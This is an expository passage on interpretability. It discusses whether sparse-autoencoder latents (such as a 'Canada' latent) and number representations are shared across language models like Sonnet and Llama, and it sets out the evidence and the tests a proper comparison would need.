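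Models with the same circle can also use it differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary base-10 addition, then in its late layers converts the sum back into a position on the circle. Another model could have an identical circle and do its arithmetic by rotating around it. The earlier intervention is compatible with both methods, since changing the starting month would change the answer under either.

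A recurring pattern of errors can come from the measurement method rather than the models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), which surveyed three model families, also used probes to read days and months. All the errors fell on the first item in the list, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the errors fell on Sunday and December instead, so they suspect that the probe causes the errors.

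### What a matching label leaves open

A label usually describes the text on which a latent fires most strongly, and two latents can fit the same description without being alike. The Canada latent in the one-layer transformer predicts Canadian place names, while the one in Sonnet responds to descriptions of the country, including its health care and its reputation for politeness. The label "Canada" fits both, but their activations might correlate only weakly.

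A single example can suggest the wrong label for a latent. Templeton and colleagues first noticed one latent because it fired on a misspelt variable name in Python. Further tests showed that it also fires on errors in other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They also found it hard to measure whether a latent fires on *all* the text that fits its label. For example, two latents could each fire only on mentions of Canada, but on different halves of those mentions, so that they never fire together.

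The examples are also selected. Bricken and colleagues took their counterparts from dictionaries of several sizes, and Sonnet's largest dictionary has about 12 million working latents. Searching that many latents for a given topic is likely to turn up something. To estimate how much two models share, researchers would have to draw latents at random from one model, look for each in the other, and count the failures. Bricken and colleagues reported two failures but gave no such count for the literature comparison.

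A concept's frequency in the text may be enough to predict whether a dictionary has a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues checked whether Sonnet's dictionaries had latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have one once the concept's frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of working latents. For the three dictionaries, that is about one mention in 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million words or tokens. If the same rule holds for other models, any two large dictionaries trained on ordinary web text should both have latents for common countries, however else the models differ. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the relevant frequency is in the language model's training text or the dictionary's, because the two collections were very similar.

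Finding a latent for a familiar concept, such as Canada, in two models is weak evidence that they share anything special. Suppose a Canada latent would appear in 99% of models if features were universal and in 95% if each model had largely its own features. Finding one would raise the odds of universality by a factor of only 1.04. An unusual feature would be more informative. Bricken and colleagues had not expected a separate latent for base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, so finding one in Sonnet would be better evidence than finding a latent for another country.

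### What a numerical test would need

To compare Sonnet with an open model by activation correlation, researchers would have to run the same text through both and align the tokens. For a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens, they would need about 120 million tokens to see it fire ten times, the minimum *SharedSAE* required for a match. To interpret the result, they would also need a same-model ceiling for Sonnet and ideally a control with shuffled weights.

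Outsiders can't do any of this because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Templeton and colleagues also withheld its size and published their results with a simplified tokenizer. They published text excerpts for each latent, mostly from public collections, and anyone could run these through an open model to see which of its latents respond. But the excerpts were chosen because the Sonnet latent fires on them. The test would not detect when an open model's latent also fires on much other text, so it would overstate the agreement between the two latents.

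Anthropic could allow a proper test without releasing the model. It could publish a table of latent activations on public text for activation correlation, and the distances between decoder directions for RSA. Testing whether paired latents have the same effect would still require running the model. Some commercial developers release weights, and researchers can already run all of these tests on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which has public dictionaries.
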